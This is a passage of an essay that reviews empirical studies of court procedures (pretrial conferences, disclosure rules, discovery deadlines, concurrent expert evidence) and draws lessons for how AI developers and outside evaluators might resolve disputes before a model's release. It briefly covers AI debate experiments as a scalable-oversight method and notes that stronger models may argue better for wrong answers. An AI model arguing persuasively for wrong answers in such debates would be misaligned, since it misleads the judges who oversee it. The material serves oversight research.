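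The conferences saved time by preventing trials. Trials averaged a little over seven hours in both groups, which fits the New Jersey finding that conferences do not shorten them. In total, trials took 158 hours in the conference group and 298 in the other. Stevenson and colleagues added the 43 hours judges spent in conferences to the conference group's total and calculated a saving of 33% of judges' time. Adding the 16 hours judges spent preparing for conferences would reduce the saving to 27%, although the trial figures leave out preparation too. The difference in trial hours could also be due to chance, because so few cases reached trial.

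Individual cases may also have settled sooner. The average time from joining the trial list to settlement was 353 days with a conference and 404 days without one, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The researchers had less reliable dates for the cases without conferences, and probably recorded some of those settlements later than they happened.

The conferences also seem to have made plaintiffs more likely to receive money. Plaintiffs received something in 95% of the cases with a conference and 80% of those without. Every plaintiff who settled after a conference received some money, compared with 85% of those who settled without one. Stevenson and colleagues suggested that judges may have encouraged defendants to pay something even when the claim was very weak. If so, some of the extra settlements were compromises that ended the dispute without establishing who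 was right. In a safety review, the equivalent would be a developer agreeing to a small extra precaution so that an evaluator drops an objection, whether or not the objection is sound.

### Why the two results differ

Rosenberg's New Jersey conferences were meant to prepare cases for trial and Ontario's to settle them, which may explain why only Ontario's produced more settlements. The judges also differed. About 49 judges held conferences in New Jersey, probably a cross-section of the bench, while Ontario used four, whom the court had selected partly for their enthusiasm. The four judges' settlement rates ranged from 72% to 100%, although the judge with the lowest rate had asked for only the kinds of case that were harder to settle.

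Ontario also barred the judge who held the conference from trying the case or telling another judge what the lawyers had said. The court believed that this would make lawyers more frank and stop judges from forcing settlements on them. New Jersey had no such rule. The idea would carry over easily to AI. The person who chairs the meeting between developer and evaluator would not be the person who decides on the release. But every Ontario conference followed this rule, so the experiment cannot show how much the rule contributed.

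The type and size of the claims probably explain less. The New Jersey experiment covered only personal injury cases, and in 68% of them the plaintiff recovered less than $3,000, whereas nearly all the Ontario claims were for more than $7,500. But in Ontario, conferences raised the settlement rate from 83% to 96% in personal injury cases and from 63% to 82% in others. Their effect was also similar for claims below $20,000, between $20,000 and $50,000, and above $50,000, though Rosenberg suggested to the Ontario team that a finer breakdown might show no effect on the smallest claims.

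Novelty may also have helped. New Jersey lawyers had been attending conferences for 12 years, while conferences were new for this class of cases in Toronto, and everyone involved knew about the experiment. Stevenson and colleagues did not see the effect fade between April and August 1976, but five months is a short time for novelty to wear off.

They planned a final report on all of the roughly 940 cases for the spring of 1978. A search in December 2026 did not find it, so it is unclear whether the effect held. Without waiting for the full results, Ontario introduced a court rule that authorised conferences from March 1978 and kept the bar on the conference judge. Law Times' *Task force seeks clarity on judicial mediation* reports that an Ontario Bar Association task force considered the system that developed an ineffective use of judges for reaching settlements, and recommended separate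 sessions for settlement and for managing the trial. Lerners' *Pre‑Trial Procedures and Trial Management Conferences*, a law firm's guide to planned reforms, describes a similar separation. These are opinions about a mature system, but they suggest caution about assuming that the early gains lasted.

### Florida: the same outcomes, three weeks sooner

A third experiment took place in the criminal courts of Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami. Most cases there ended in plea bargains, which the lawyers normally negotiated on their own. Heinz and Kerstetter, in *Pretrial Settlement Conference* (1979), tested a conference in front of the judge that the defendant, the victim and the police could also attend. They randomly assigned 378 of 1,074 cases to a conference. The rest served as controls, including some that had closed before the experiment began and some from three judges who held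 no conferences.

Only 287 of the 378 conferences took place. The full evaluation, also titled *Pretrial Settlement Conference* (Kerstetter and Heinz, 1979), lists mostly practical reasons for the cancellations. In nearly 22% of cancellations, the case had already settled or gone to a programme outside the courts. In 27%, someone essential was missing, most often the defence lawyer, and in 17% a lawyer thought the case was not ready. More serious cases were less likely to have a conference, at least with one of the judges.

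The conferences lasted about ten minutes on average. About a quarter ended in a settlement and nearly half in a tentative one. Cases closed roughly three weeks sooner in all three courtrooms that used conferences, where the average had been 126 days. The other three courtrooms saw no similar change. But the proportions of settlements, trials and dismissals stayed much the same, as did the share of defendants found guilty and the general pattern of sentences.

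Heinz and Kerstetter suggested several reasons for this result. A joint meeting replaced a series of separate conversations, the conference may have encouraged lawyers to review their cases carefully, and a formal court date may have made them less likely to ask for postponements. The result is the most encouraging one for a fixed meeting before an AI release, since it suggests that a meeting can speed up a decision without changing it. However, the Dade County discussions were superficial. The judge began by saying that everyone would assume the defendant was guilty, so the conference was not designed to test guilt, the most important fact in the case. In one conference the defendant brought a surprise witness, and the judge postponed the case so that the lawyers could investigate. A safety meeting would need to produce new evidence like this much more often.

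### What agreement can hide

In all three experiments, the researchers could count settlements and days but could not check whether the outcomes were correct. For *An Experimental Examination of Pretrial Conference Techniques*, Walker and Thibaut (1970) had 144 law students and recent graduates negotiate in a laboratory on behalf of two brothers who had inherited five pieces of land. Each brother valued the possible dividing lines differently, and a trial would leave each with an estimated 195 points, so a good settlement could make both better off. Agreement is a reasonable goal in a dispute like this, where the parties are dividing something and no division is true or false.

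A developer and an evaluator can settle a dispute about who should pay for extra safety tests by reaching an agreement. Agreement isn't enough to settle whether a model can break into a bank, because both parties could be wrong. Experiments can measure accuracy only if the researchers know the right answer, so they usually have to invent the case.

### Do advocates find and share more evidence?

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether people look harder for evidence when they represent one side, a claim close to the theory of advocates. They gave 104 first-year law students an invented case. During an argument in a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something towards him, and Adams stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

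Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass to the judge. Half of the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers controlled the supply of facts so that 25%, 50% or 75% of those a student found would favour the student's side.

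The advocates searched harder only when the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts favoured them, they bought 26 facts on average, while the students working for the court bought about 20. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they bought. The advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while the students working for the court passed on a nearly balanced sample of what they had found. Advocates were slightly more forthcoming when they faced another advocate.

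Advocates who search hard and report selectively can mislead a judge. When two advocates opposed each other, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the stronger case bought 17. If each had passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would have received about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger. The weaker side would have appeared to have 35% of the evidence when it had 25%. A reviewer who hears only from a developer and a committed critic could likewise think a one-sided question is closer than it is. Requiring both to hand over everything they found would correct this, and is a better remedy than asking them to argue more fairly.

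In an experiment published in 1972, the same three researchers also found that a decision-maker's earlier bias had less influence on the verdict when two people presented the opposing facts than when one person presented them all.

### When two-sided argument gives the right answer

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) measured accuracy directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. They set up disputes in which one party, "Mr. Right", deserved to win and the other, "Mr. Wrong", did not. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence, and the referee stayed passive until it was time to decide. In the judge-led version, the referee controlled the investigation and questioned the parties as witnesses.

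When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited him, the judge-led procedure exposed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. But when Mr. Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The first situation closely resembles a release decision in which only the developer knows about a bad test result. An outside evaluator who does not suspect that the result exists will not know what to ask about, and a debate between the two may never touch on it. Someone with the power to question the developer's staff and inspect its records would probably do better. But a list of every test the developer ran, even without the scores, could change this by giving the evaluator the kind of clue that helped Mr. Right.

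*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examines disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. In these disputes, referees in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the disputed money equally, and they did not draw the inferences that Shin's 1998 model predicted. Judge-led decisions were more accurate, which also contradicted the model. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model who cannot tell which side is right may likewise approve a restricted release because it lies halfway between them, although the restriction might be pointless for a safe AI model and far too weak for a dangerous one.

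### AI models as opposing advocates

AI researchers have run similar experiments with models as the advocates. In this method, called debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about stories that the debating models could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

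*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model that had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than without any help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed. The models in both studies were far weaker than those of late 2026, and a more capable model might be better at defending wrong answers as well as right ones.

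In the story experiments, both debaters had the whole text and the judge could check their quotations. A developer and an outside evaluator would be in the same position only if the evaluator could read the developer's full test records and the decision-maker could check what each side quoted from them.

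## Studies of court reforms: deadlines, early management and mandatory disclosure

Courts have often changed their rules to get evidence to both sides earlier, and researchers have followed thousands of real lawsuits to see what happened. These studies are much larger than the experiments on pretrial conferences, but they are less reliable about causes. The cases were not assigned at random, so a court that adopted a new rule may also have differed from other courts in ways that affected the results.

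### An American reform that changed little

The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required every US federal district court to write a plan for reducing cost and delay. Ten pilot districts had to include certain principles in their plans, such as early control of each case by a judge, limits on discovery, and referral of suitable cases to mediation or a similar process. Ten comparison districts could leave these principles out.

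RAND, a non-profit research organisation, spent five years evaluating the programme. The 20 districts had about a third of all federal judges and cases. RAND's researchers followed a random sample of more than 12,000 cases from filing to the end, and surveyed the judges, lawyers and litigants involved (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996, *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*). The pilot programme had little effect on how long cases took, what they cost, how satisfied people were or how fairly they felt they were treated.

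The main reason seems to be that judges carried on as before. They spent the same average time on civil cases, and the great majority said they had not changed how they managed them. Six pilot districts planned to sort cases into tracks, such as standard and complex, but only one did this for a substantial number of cases. The Act was so loosely worded that many courts could describe their existing practice as compliance, and it had no effective way to make courts carry out their plans. Some judges also resented it as interference by Congress. AI developers could just as easily claim to comply with a rule requiring them to "engage early" with outside evaluators without changing what they do.

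One part of the Act may have worked. Twice a year, the courts had to publish how many old cases each judge still had open. The number of cases more than three years old then fell, even though the total number of open cases kept rising. Something else could have caused the fall, but publication takes few resources. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing the objections that each developer has not yet answered, with their dates.

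### Which procedures saved time

The programme as a whole changed little, but individual judges managed their cases very differently. The RAND team used these differences to estimate the effect of each procedure, adjusting for case features such as complexity and the money at stake.

| Procedure | Time to disposition | Lawyers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Early management by a judge | 1.5 months shorter | Median of 95 hours, against 60 without it |
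| Early trial date, on top of early management | A further 1.5 to 2 months shorter | No separate figure |
| Discovery deadline cut from six months to four | 1.5 months shorter | 17 hours less |
| Compulsory early disclosure | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mediation or neutral evaluation | No significant change | No significant change |

Early management, in which the judge began managing a case within six months of its filing, saved time but raised the median cost for each litigant from $9,000 to $12,000. Lawyers had to attend extra meetings and prepare more documents for the judge. Discovery deadlines also prompted some lawyers to start collecting evidence in cases that would otherwise have settled soon. A dispute procedure that began automatically for every new AI model would create similar work, even for models whose safety nobody disputed.

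The extra cost also helps explain how early management saved time. Lawyers appeared to do much the same work in a shorter period, so the procedure must have mostly removed waiting. Lawsuits involve a lot of waiting, and the longer ones in the study typically took more than a year. A release review that lasts a few weeks has much less waiting to remove, although some reviews do include idle time. The DeepMind review took three months at about a day a week, so its reviewers might have finished in under three weeks working full time.

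Setting the trial date early had the largest effect of any part of early management. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed date for the release decision, announced when testing begins. But a trial date puts pressure on both sides, because each risks arriving unprepared. If the model will be released on the fixed date regardless, only the evaluator is under pressure, and the developer gains by answering questions slowly. The default outcome on that date would need to be different, such as a restricted release if the developer has not handed over the agreed evidence.

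The shorter discovery deadline was the only procedure in the table that saved both time and work. It cut the length of a typical case by about 10% and lawyers' hours by about 25%, or 17 hours. The lawyers may have dropped pointless requests or stopped before they found something important, and both would look like savings in the data. Short deadlines are riskier for AI because some tests have a minimum length. The most thorough tests that the AI Security Institute planned could take several weeks, and a deadline shorter than that would rule them out.

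### Neutral opinions and mediation

The evaluation covered six court programmes that offered mediation or early neutral evaluation. In neutral evaluation, an experienced outsider hears both sides soon after filing and gives an opinion on the strengths of each case. None of the six programmes significantly changed the length of cases, lawyers' costs or views of fairness. Running the programmes cost the courts $130 to $490 per case.

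Cases that went through a programme were more likely to end in a payment, and fewer ended with the plaintiff giving up or a judge deciding from the written filings alone. Ontario's pretrial conferences had a similar effect. For both, it is unclear whether the extra payments were deserved.

Lawyers and litigants liked the programmes, but many lawyers thought the sessions took place before the parties were ready to settle. A neutral expert on AI safety could also give an opinion too early. If the developer had not yet handed over its test records, the opinion would rest on the evidence the developer had chosen to publish, and the evaluator would have little reason to accept it.

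### Why the package was supposed to cost nothing

Kakalik and colleagues recommended combining three of the procedures: early management, an early trial date and a shorter discovery deadline. They estimated that the combination would save four to five months, or about 30% of the median length of cases that lasted at least nine months. The procedures' separate effects add up to four and a half to five months.

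The researchers expected no significant change in cost, because early management added work and the shorter deadline removed it. But in the published figures, early management was associated with 35 more lawyer hours and the shorter deadline saved 17, a net increase of 18. The researchers found no statistically significant net change. That doesn't rule out a modest increase, which is hard to detect because lawyers' hours vary so much between cases.

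The package might also have less effect in other courts. The judges who used these procedures had chosen them, and some were probably enthusiastic managers who also worked hard to get cases settled. A reluctant judge who set an early trial date because a rule required it might achieve much less. The RAND team therefore called its estimates an upper bound on the effect of wider use.

### The value of a joint plan

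The committee that drafts the federal civil rules later asked RAND to reanalyze the same data. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) concentrated on 1,624 cases that had lasted more than nine months. Its main advance was to study procedures in combination, particularly whether early management worked better in districts that required the two sides' lawyers to meet and write a joint plan for discovery and case management.

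| Early management combined with | Estimated time saved | Lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| A required joint plan and an early trial date | 104 days | Almost no change |
| A required joint plan only | 85 days | Almost no change |
| An early trial date only | Little different from having both | About 26 to 31 more |
| Neither | 29 days | About 26 to 31 more |

Early management no longer added work where districts required a plan, which better explains how a court could speed up cases without raising costs. The plan may have helped lawyers avoid unnecessary requests, but judges in those districts may also have managed cases better in ways the researchers did not measure. The estimates are also imprecise. For early management with a plan but no early trial date, the data were compatible with anything from 20 fewer hours of work to 28 more.

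The 29-day saving in the last row of the table was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between cases in the same district. A judge's early involvement apparently did little unless it produced a joint plan or a trial date. In an early meeting between an AI developer and an evaluator, the equivalent plan would list the tests, the access each side needs and the date of each result, and the two sides would agree on it before either had seen the scores. Plans seemed to help most in complex, high-stakes cases and those with difficult discovery, which a dispute about a frontier model would resemble.

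The reanalysis also confirmed the earlier finding on deadlines. Cutting the typical discovery period from 180 days to 120 was associated with cases ending about 55 days sooner and taking 15 fewer hours of lawyers' time. Simple cases were an exception, probably because they needed little discovery anyway. But a much older study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found that deadlines could add work. In the 3,000 cases it examined, all of which ended in 1975, limits on the time for discovery shortened cases but increased the amount of discovery, perhaps because lawyers had less time to think about what they needed and asked for more. The evidence that deadlines save time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they save work.

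Most cases had no serious discovery problem. In 38% of ordinary civil cases, lawyers spent no time on discovery, and only a minority of cases had very high costs. Kakalik and colleagues advised rule-makers to concentrate on that minority, but admitted that courts needed better ways to identify such cases early. For AI, this supports a short first step for every model and a longer procedure only where an evaluator raises a specific objection.

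### Compulsory disclosure on paper

Few parties in the cases RAND studied revealed everything, so the team was mostly unable to study the effects of full disclosure. Its finding that early disclosure made no difference is therefore less discouraging than it looks for AI, where access to the developer's evidence is a large part of the problem.

In districts where early disclosure was compulsory, lawyers reported it in 60% of cases. They described half of these disclosures as full and half as "pro forma", so only about 30% of cases had full disclosure. In districts that merely encouraged disclosure, it took place in 45% of cases, far fewer than complete unravelling would produce. Lawyers described 57% of disclosures across all districts as full. If that rate applied in the voluntary districts, about 26% of cases there had full disclosure. The compulsory rule may thus have raised the share of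 cases with full disclosure by only about four percentage points, too little to have much effect on the average case.

Cases in which lawyers disclosed voluntarily took an estimated 14 fewer hours of work than similar cases without disclosure. The disclosure may not be the cause, since cooperative lawyers and friendly disputes may produce both early disclosure and less work. If disclosure itself saved the hours, compulsory disclosure should have saved some too, but it did not. Similarly, when AI developers volunteer unusually detailed evidence, their reviews may go smoothly because they had little to hide rather than because the extra detail helped.

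The 1996 analysis found one promising exception in three districts that required parties to reveal all significant information bearing on either side's claims, including facts that helped their opponent. Most disclosure rules in the study covered only the evidence for a party's own side, or only some kinds of case. Lawyers in the three districts worked significantly fewer hours, although their cases did not end sooner. With only three districts, the difference in hours could easily have come from something else about those courts.

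Compulsory disclosure did not cause the many extra disputes over compliance that critics had predicted, and requests for a judge to enforce the duty were extremely rare. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because half of the compulsory disclosures were only a formality. Lawyers could ignore an inadequate disclosure and ask for the same documents through ordinary discovery, an option that outside evaluators of AI models usually lack.

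### Employment cases: a changing comparison group

In 2011 a group of lawyers who usually represented either employees or employers agreed on a standard list of information to exchange in lawsuits over dismissals and similar decisions. Both sides had to provide it automatically within 30 days of the employer's first formal response. About 75 federal judges adopted the list.

An early evaluation of the pilot, summarised in the legal journal Judicature, compared 477 pilot cases with 672 other employment cases. The median case took 275 days in the pilot and 286 outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But pilot cases seemed more likely to settle, with court records showing a settlement in 51% of them and 30% of the others. Lawyers asked the judge to resolve a discovery dispute in 12% of pilot cases and 21% of the others.

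Three years later, Cantone and Lee repeated the comparison with 869 pilot cases and a new sample of 873 others. This time the pilot cases took longer, with a median of 11.5 months against 10.2. Most of them came from Connecticut, and without that district the medians were 10.6 and 10.2 months, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The apparent effect on settlement almost disappeared, because the rate for pilot cases was nearly unchanged at 48%, while the new comparison group settled at a rate of 45%, compared with 30% for the first group. The first result had depended largely on which ordinary cases the researchers happened to compare with the pilot.

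The reduction in discovery disputes remained, with disputes in 22% of pilot cases against 31% of the others. Much of the reduction came from fewer requests for protective orders, which limit who may see confidential documents. The pilot came with a model order, which judges in Connecticut usually issued at the start without anyone asking. Requests for protective orders were about half as common in the pilot as elsewhere (12% against 25%). Motions to compel, in which one side complains that the other is withholding something, were nearly as common in the pilot as outside it (10% against 12%).

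The pilot therefore only weakly supports the claim that early disclosure prevents arguments over missing evidence. It more strongly supports preparing a standard confidentiality agreement in advance, which would give outside evaluators of AI models one less thing to negotiate in the few weeks before a release.

### Utah: a penalty that needs no complaint

In November 2011, Utah changed its rules for nearly all civil cases. Each side had to disclose the documents it might use at trial, name its witnesses and describe what each would say. A party could not use evidence that it failed to disclose in time.

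The state also limited discovery according to the amount at stake. In claims for $50,000 or less, each side could question witnesses for up to three hours before trial, and the parties had 120 days to finish collecting facts. In claims for $300,000 or more, the limits were 30 hours and 210 days. Before trial, a party could either read a report from the other side's expert or question the expert, but not both. If the party chose the report, the expert could not go beyond it at trial.

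The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that advises American courts, compared cases filed before and after the change. Cases of every type and size tended to end sooner. The settlement rate rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in most groups of cases other than debt collection and family disputes. Disputes over discovery became less common in the largest claims and in small claims other than debt collection, with no significant change in the middle group. In debt collection they doubled, from 2.6% to 5.2% of cases. Discovery disputes also arose about four months earlier. Earlier disputes are useful because there is still time to act on the answer, and they would be the main aim of an AI procedure.

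The new disclosure duty may not have caused all of these changes. Settlements also rose in cases where the defendant never responded to the lawsuit, even though the researchers had expected no discovery in those cases. They called this an unexpected "shadow effect", but settlements could equally have been rising in Utah for some unrelated reason. Some of the fall in discovery disputes may also be due to a fast procedure for resolving them, introduced in one large district and later across the state. Each side wrote no more than four pages, and a judge then decided the matter by telephone.

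Lawyers often missed the deadlines, so the deadlines cannot simply explain why cases moved faster. Lawyers reported finishing the collection of facts on time in 38% of the smallest cases, 25% of medium-sized ones and none of the largest. The deadlines may still have made them work faster than before. But the largest cases are the most like an AI dispute, and the missed deadlines in those cases are a reason not to adopt a similar timetable without a way to enforce it.

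Utah's size limits also apparently led some plaintiffs to claim more money in order to get more discovery. After the change, fewer cases fell into the smallest category, even though more of the eventual awards were below $50,000. If a procedure grew longer with a model's estimated danger, AI developers would have the opposite incentive, to estimate the danger low, so somebody else should choose the category.

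### A duty to reveal unfavourable facts

Between 2017 and 2020, federal courts in Arizona and the Northern District of Illinois ran a more demanding test, the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot. It required parties to disclose relevant facts early, whether those facts helped or hurt them. The oven maker in the opening example would have had to volunteer its engineer's memo about fires. Cantone and Lee also evaluated this pilot, and the Federal Judicial Center published their final report in November 2022.

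The COVID-19 pandemic slowed the courts from the spring of 2020, so any estimate of the pilot's effect on speed depends on how researchers allow for it. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure shortens the average case from 12 months to 9, and that the pandemic adds 6 months to any case still open when it begins. If 70% of the pilot cases but only 10% of the comparison cases are open at that point, the pilot cases will average 13.2 months and the comparison cases 12.6. The pilot would appear to slow cases down, even though disclosure had shortened them by an average of three months.

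Attributing too much of the delay to the pandemic when adjusting the results would cause the opposite error, exaggerating the pilot's benefit.

Mandatory disclosure could also speed up cases in which nobody discloses anything, because a party that will soon have to reveal bad news may settle first. A developer facing the same duty might fix a fault, or delay a release, before anyone outside saw the evidence. That would be good for safety, but the review's records would show little sign of it.

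### Why the disclosure studies disagree

| Reform | What parties had to disclose | Compliance | Comparison cases | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts in the RAND study with compulsory rules | Usually evidence for their own side; in three districts, evidence for both | Half of disclosures were pro forma | Cases in other districts | None found |
| Employment pilot | A standard list of information | Unknown | Cases under other judges | None in 2015; slower in 2018 |
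| Utah | Evidence they might use at trial | Courts excluded evidence disclosed late | Earlier cases in Utah | Faster |

The scope of the disclosure duty explains some of the pattern. A party that discloses only the evidence it plans to use tells its opponent little about the weaknesses of its case, so the opponent still has to search for them. The broad duty in the 2017 pilot would remove more of that work if parties complied, and the lower hours in RAND's three exceptional districts fit this explanation. Utah does not fit it, because its duty was narrow and its cases still ended sooner. But Utah introduced disclosure together with deadlines and strict limits on discovery, and RAND had already linked shorter deadlines to faster cases, so disclosure may have contributed little.

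Enforcement also differed. Utah's penalty was unusually simple, because a party that failed to disclose evidence could not use it. Courts did not have to search for violations, since they would learn of one when the party tried to present the undisclosed evidence. This works only for evidence that a party wants to present. The oven maker would not want to use the engineer's memo, so the penalty would give it no reason to disclose the memo. A rule that developers may not rely on tests they failed to disclose in advance would similarly encourage them to disclose reassuring results but not alarming ones. To obtain the alarming results, a regulator would need to inspect the developer's records and punish it for leaving tests out.

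The choice of comparison cases probably explains at least as much of these studies' results as the rules do. The settlement effect in the employment pilot nearly vanished with a new comparison group. Comparing Utah with its own past avoids differences between states but can't separate the reform's effects from those of everything else that changed over the same years. RAND avoided that problem by comparing districts at the same time, but its comparison can't separate the effects of the rules from those of each court's habits. Because the results are so fragile, a court or regulator should not expect a disclosure duty to save time. The case for requiring developers to disclose has to be that disclosure brings out evidence that would otherwise stay hidden, which these studies barely examined.

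### Nobody checked the outcomes

The RAND, employment and Utah studies measured how long cases took, how they ended and how much work or argument they involved. Some also measured what participants thought of the process. None measured whether the right side won. Rosenberg had found signs of more complete evidence at trial in New Jersey, but the later, much larger studies included no comparable measure.

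Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for a measure of whether verdicts are correct. In the RAND data, about 90% of lawyers considered the management of their case fair, with little variation between procedures, so a survey could hardly detect an improvement. Lawyers' impressions also sometimes conflicted with the records even on simpler matters, such as whether a procedure had saved time. There is no reason to expect them to judge verdicts more accurately, especially when they had argued for one side.

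Settlement rates and speed can improve while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a shorter deadline stops the bakery's lawyers one week before they would have found the memo about fires. They settle for a small sum, the case ends two months early, and both sides save on fees. By the measures used in every study described here, the case would count as a success for the deadline.

The rule for deciding how long a delay is worth uses T, the number of days a procedure takes, and d, the chance that it finds a serious fault. Court studies can help estimate T, but they provide no estimate of d. AI researchers could measure d more directly than courts can, because they can train a model to have a known fault. They could then give copies of the model to groups of evaluators who don't know about the fault, vary the groups' deadlines and access to the developer's records, and count how often each group finds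 it.

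## Pilots and surveys on disagreement between expert witnesses

When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree about whether a test was sound, both are usually specialists, but the person making the decision often is not. Judges face the same problem when engineers or doctors contradict each other in court. In the 1970s, Australian tribunals began experimenting with concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts testify in a joint session. England added it to its court rules in 2013. In both countries, written steps before the trial prepare for the joint session. Most of the evidence about these written steps comes from the opinions of people who took part.

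### From separate reports to a joint session

Each expert first writes a report alone, and then the two sides exchange the reports. This commits each expert to a position before the other can influence it. The Australian code of conduct also requires experts to list their assumptions and to say if a lack of data makes an opinion provisional.

The experts then meet without lawyers. Rares (2017), in *Using the "Hot Tub"*, drew on his experience as an Australian barrister and judge to argue that opposing experts often differ only because each side gave them different assumptions. In one of his cases, the experts agreed on everything once each accepted the other's assumptions, which left only a question of fact for other witnesses. Two AI specialists might likewise disagree about a hacking test because one assumes attackers would use the model as sold and the other assumes they would build extra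 tools for it. A meeting would show that they disagree only about what attackers would do.

After the meeting, the experts write the joint statement so that the judge and lawyers know what they no longer need to examine. Rares described a dispute over the value of an easement (a right over someone else's land) in which the experts' reports made a stack more than a metre high. In their joint reports, the experts settled most of the issues outside valuation and reduced the rest to a few small points. But the valuers on one side put the easement at $20 million to $30 million, and those on the other at about $1 million. The four valuers gave evidence together in a day and a quarter, and Rares thought questioning them separately would have taken well over six days.

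The agenda for the session also comes from the joint statement. Some English judges prefer to write their own agenda, because lawyers tend to include too many issues for fear of leaving one out. In a case about steel piles for an offshore wind farm, the judge limited each side to six topics per field of expertise and allowed a day and a half for each field.

Under the English rule, which Jackson (2016) reprints in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, the judge begins each issue by asking each expert for a view and may invite the other expert to comment or ask questions. The lawyers then ask their questions but should not repeat ground already covered. Finally, the judge may summarise each position and ask the experts to correct the summary. In the Australian version that Rares describes, the experts begin by explaining the main issues in their own words, and the lawyers have more room to cross-examine.

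A joint session can expose a misunderstanding that remained after the earlier steps. In an Australian case about whether a financial adviser had properly assessed its clients' risk of losing their homes, one expert counted the family home as part of the investments and the other left it out. When they gave evidence together, it became clear that one was estimating the risk to all of a client's assets, while the other was estimating the risk that bad investments would force the client to sell the home. They then largely agreed on the right analysis for each question.

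The session can also be much shorter than separate questioning. In *Re Baby X* (2011), an English case about the care of a disabled child, the judge drew up an agenda from three experts' reports and discussions and put the same questions to each of them, topic by topic. He wrote that the evidence took four hours and might otherwise have taken two days. The two days were his estimate, since the court did not also hear the evidence through separate questioning.

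### The Manchester pilot

England began a two-year pilot of concurrent evidence in specialist courts in Manchester in June 2010. Both sides had to consent. Judges ordered joint sessions in a wide range of cases, but most settled, and only three had finished when researchers at University College London published an interim evaluation in January 2012.

In *The heat is on*, Pamplin (2012) summarised the questionnaires from the three cases, which concerned the quality of some motor vehicles, damage to a cargo, and the position of a property boundary. Most participants found the sessions efficient and focused, but few thought they had saved much money. The judge in the boundary case estimated that the session had cut court time by as much as half, but pointed out that the parties had already incurred their costs by then.

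In the vehicle case, the judge and the winning side's solicitor thought the session tested the evidence more rigorously than ordinary cross-examination would have, while both barristers and the losing side's solicitor thought it was less rigorous. The barristers may have noticed real gaps in the questioning or disliked giving up control of it, but one case is not enough to tell which.

The sample was so small that one missing form mattered. The interim evaluation recorded no reply from either expert in the boundary case, but one of them told Pamplin that he had returned his questionnaire. He had been positive about the session but complained that the losing side's barrister had still cross-examined in the old way.

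The evaluators acknowledged that they had too little data for firm conclusions, but recommended adding concurrent evidence to the court rules. The rule that followed in April 2013 dropped the requirement for consent. There is little reason to think the procedure caused the pilot's many settlements, since no lawyer in a later survey said that the prospect of concurrent evidence had led to an earlier settlement.

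### The 2016 survey

That survey was part of the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). The Civil Justice Council, a public body that monitors the civil courts, carried out the study. It sent questionnaires to about 50 judges and advertised separate ones to lawyers and expert witnesses. Fourteen judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts replied. Only half of these judges had ordered a joint session, and six of them answered the questions about its effects.

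| Share who thought concurrent evidence did better than other methods at | Judges (6) | Lawyers (32) | Experts (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time in court | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Saving the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 59% |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |

One changed answer would move any figure in the judges' column by 17 percentage points, so those figures are less decisive than they look. The lawyers' answers are weaker evidence about English courts than the study's title suggests, because most of the lawyers had seen joint sessions in arbitration, where the parties hire a private decision-maker, and only four had seen one in a court in England or Wales. The parties had agreed to the session in about three-quarters of the lawyers' cases, so the results mostly describe willing participants. A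 developer and evaluator forced into a joint session might find it less useful.

The experts were the least convinced that the quality of evidence improved, although they presumably understood the technical issues best. They were almost evenly split on whether experts give evidence more neutrally in a joint session, with 44% saying yes and 42% no, but 62% thought the court could understand the evidence better.

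The finding on court time is better supported, because a majority of every group reported a saving and several judges gave figures. In the wind farm case, the experts took three days instead of an estimated five. Five of the 14 lawyers who did not report a saving said that the experts had also gone through a full cross-examination. This explains some of the disagreement among the lawyers, since a joint session saves little time if it only adds another round of questions.

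Judges had to prepare more, because they needed to know the material well enough to lead the questioning. The wind farm judge called this "a huge burden" and compared it to preparing a cross-examination in every field. Another judge reported usually having time only to skim the reports. The Civil Justice Council concluded that the extra preparation may sometimes have outweighed the time saved in court. Jackson, the judge whose proposals led to the English rule, replied that judges have to master the evidence sooner or later, and that doing it early makes the judgment easier to write.

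If a joint session saves one day of hearings but adds two days to the judge's preparation, the judge spends one more day on the case overall, while two experts and two teams of lawyers each save a day. That may be worthwhile for a court, but it could delay a release decision if everyone has to wait for the same neutral reviewer. The reviewer would also need the reports well before the meeting, so a developer that delivered its evidence the night before would leave too little time to prepare.

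### Are the judges the right people to ask?

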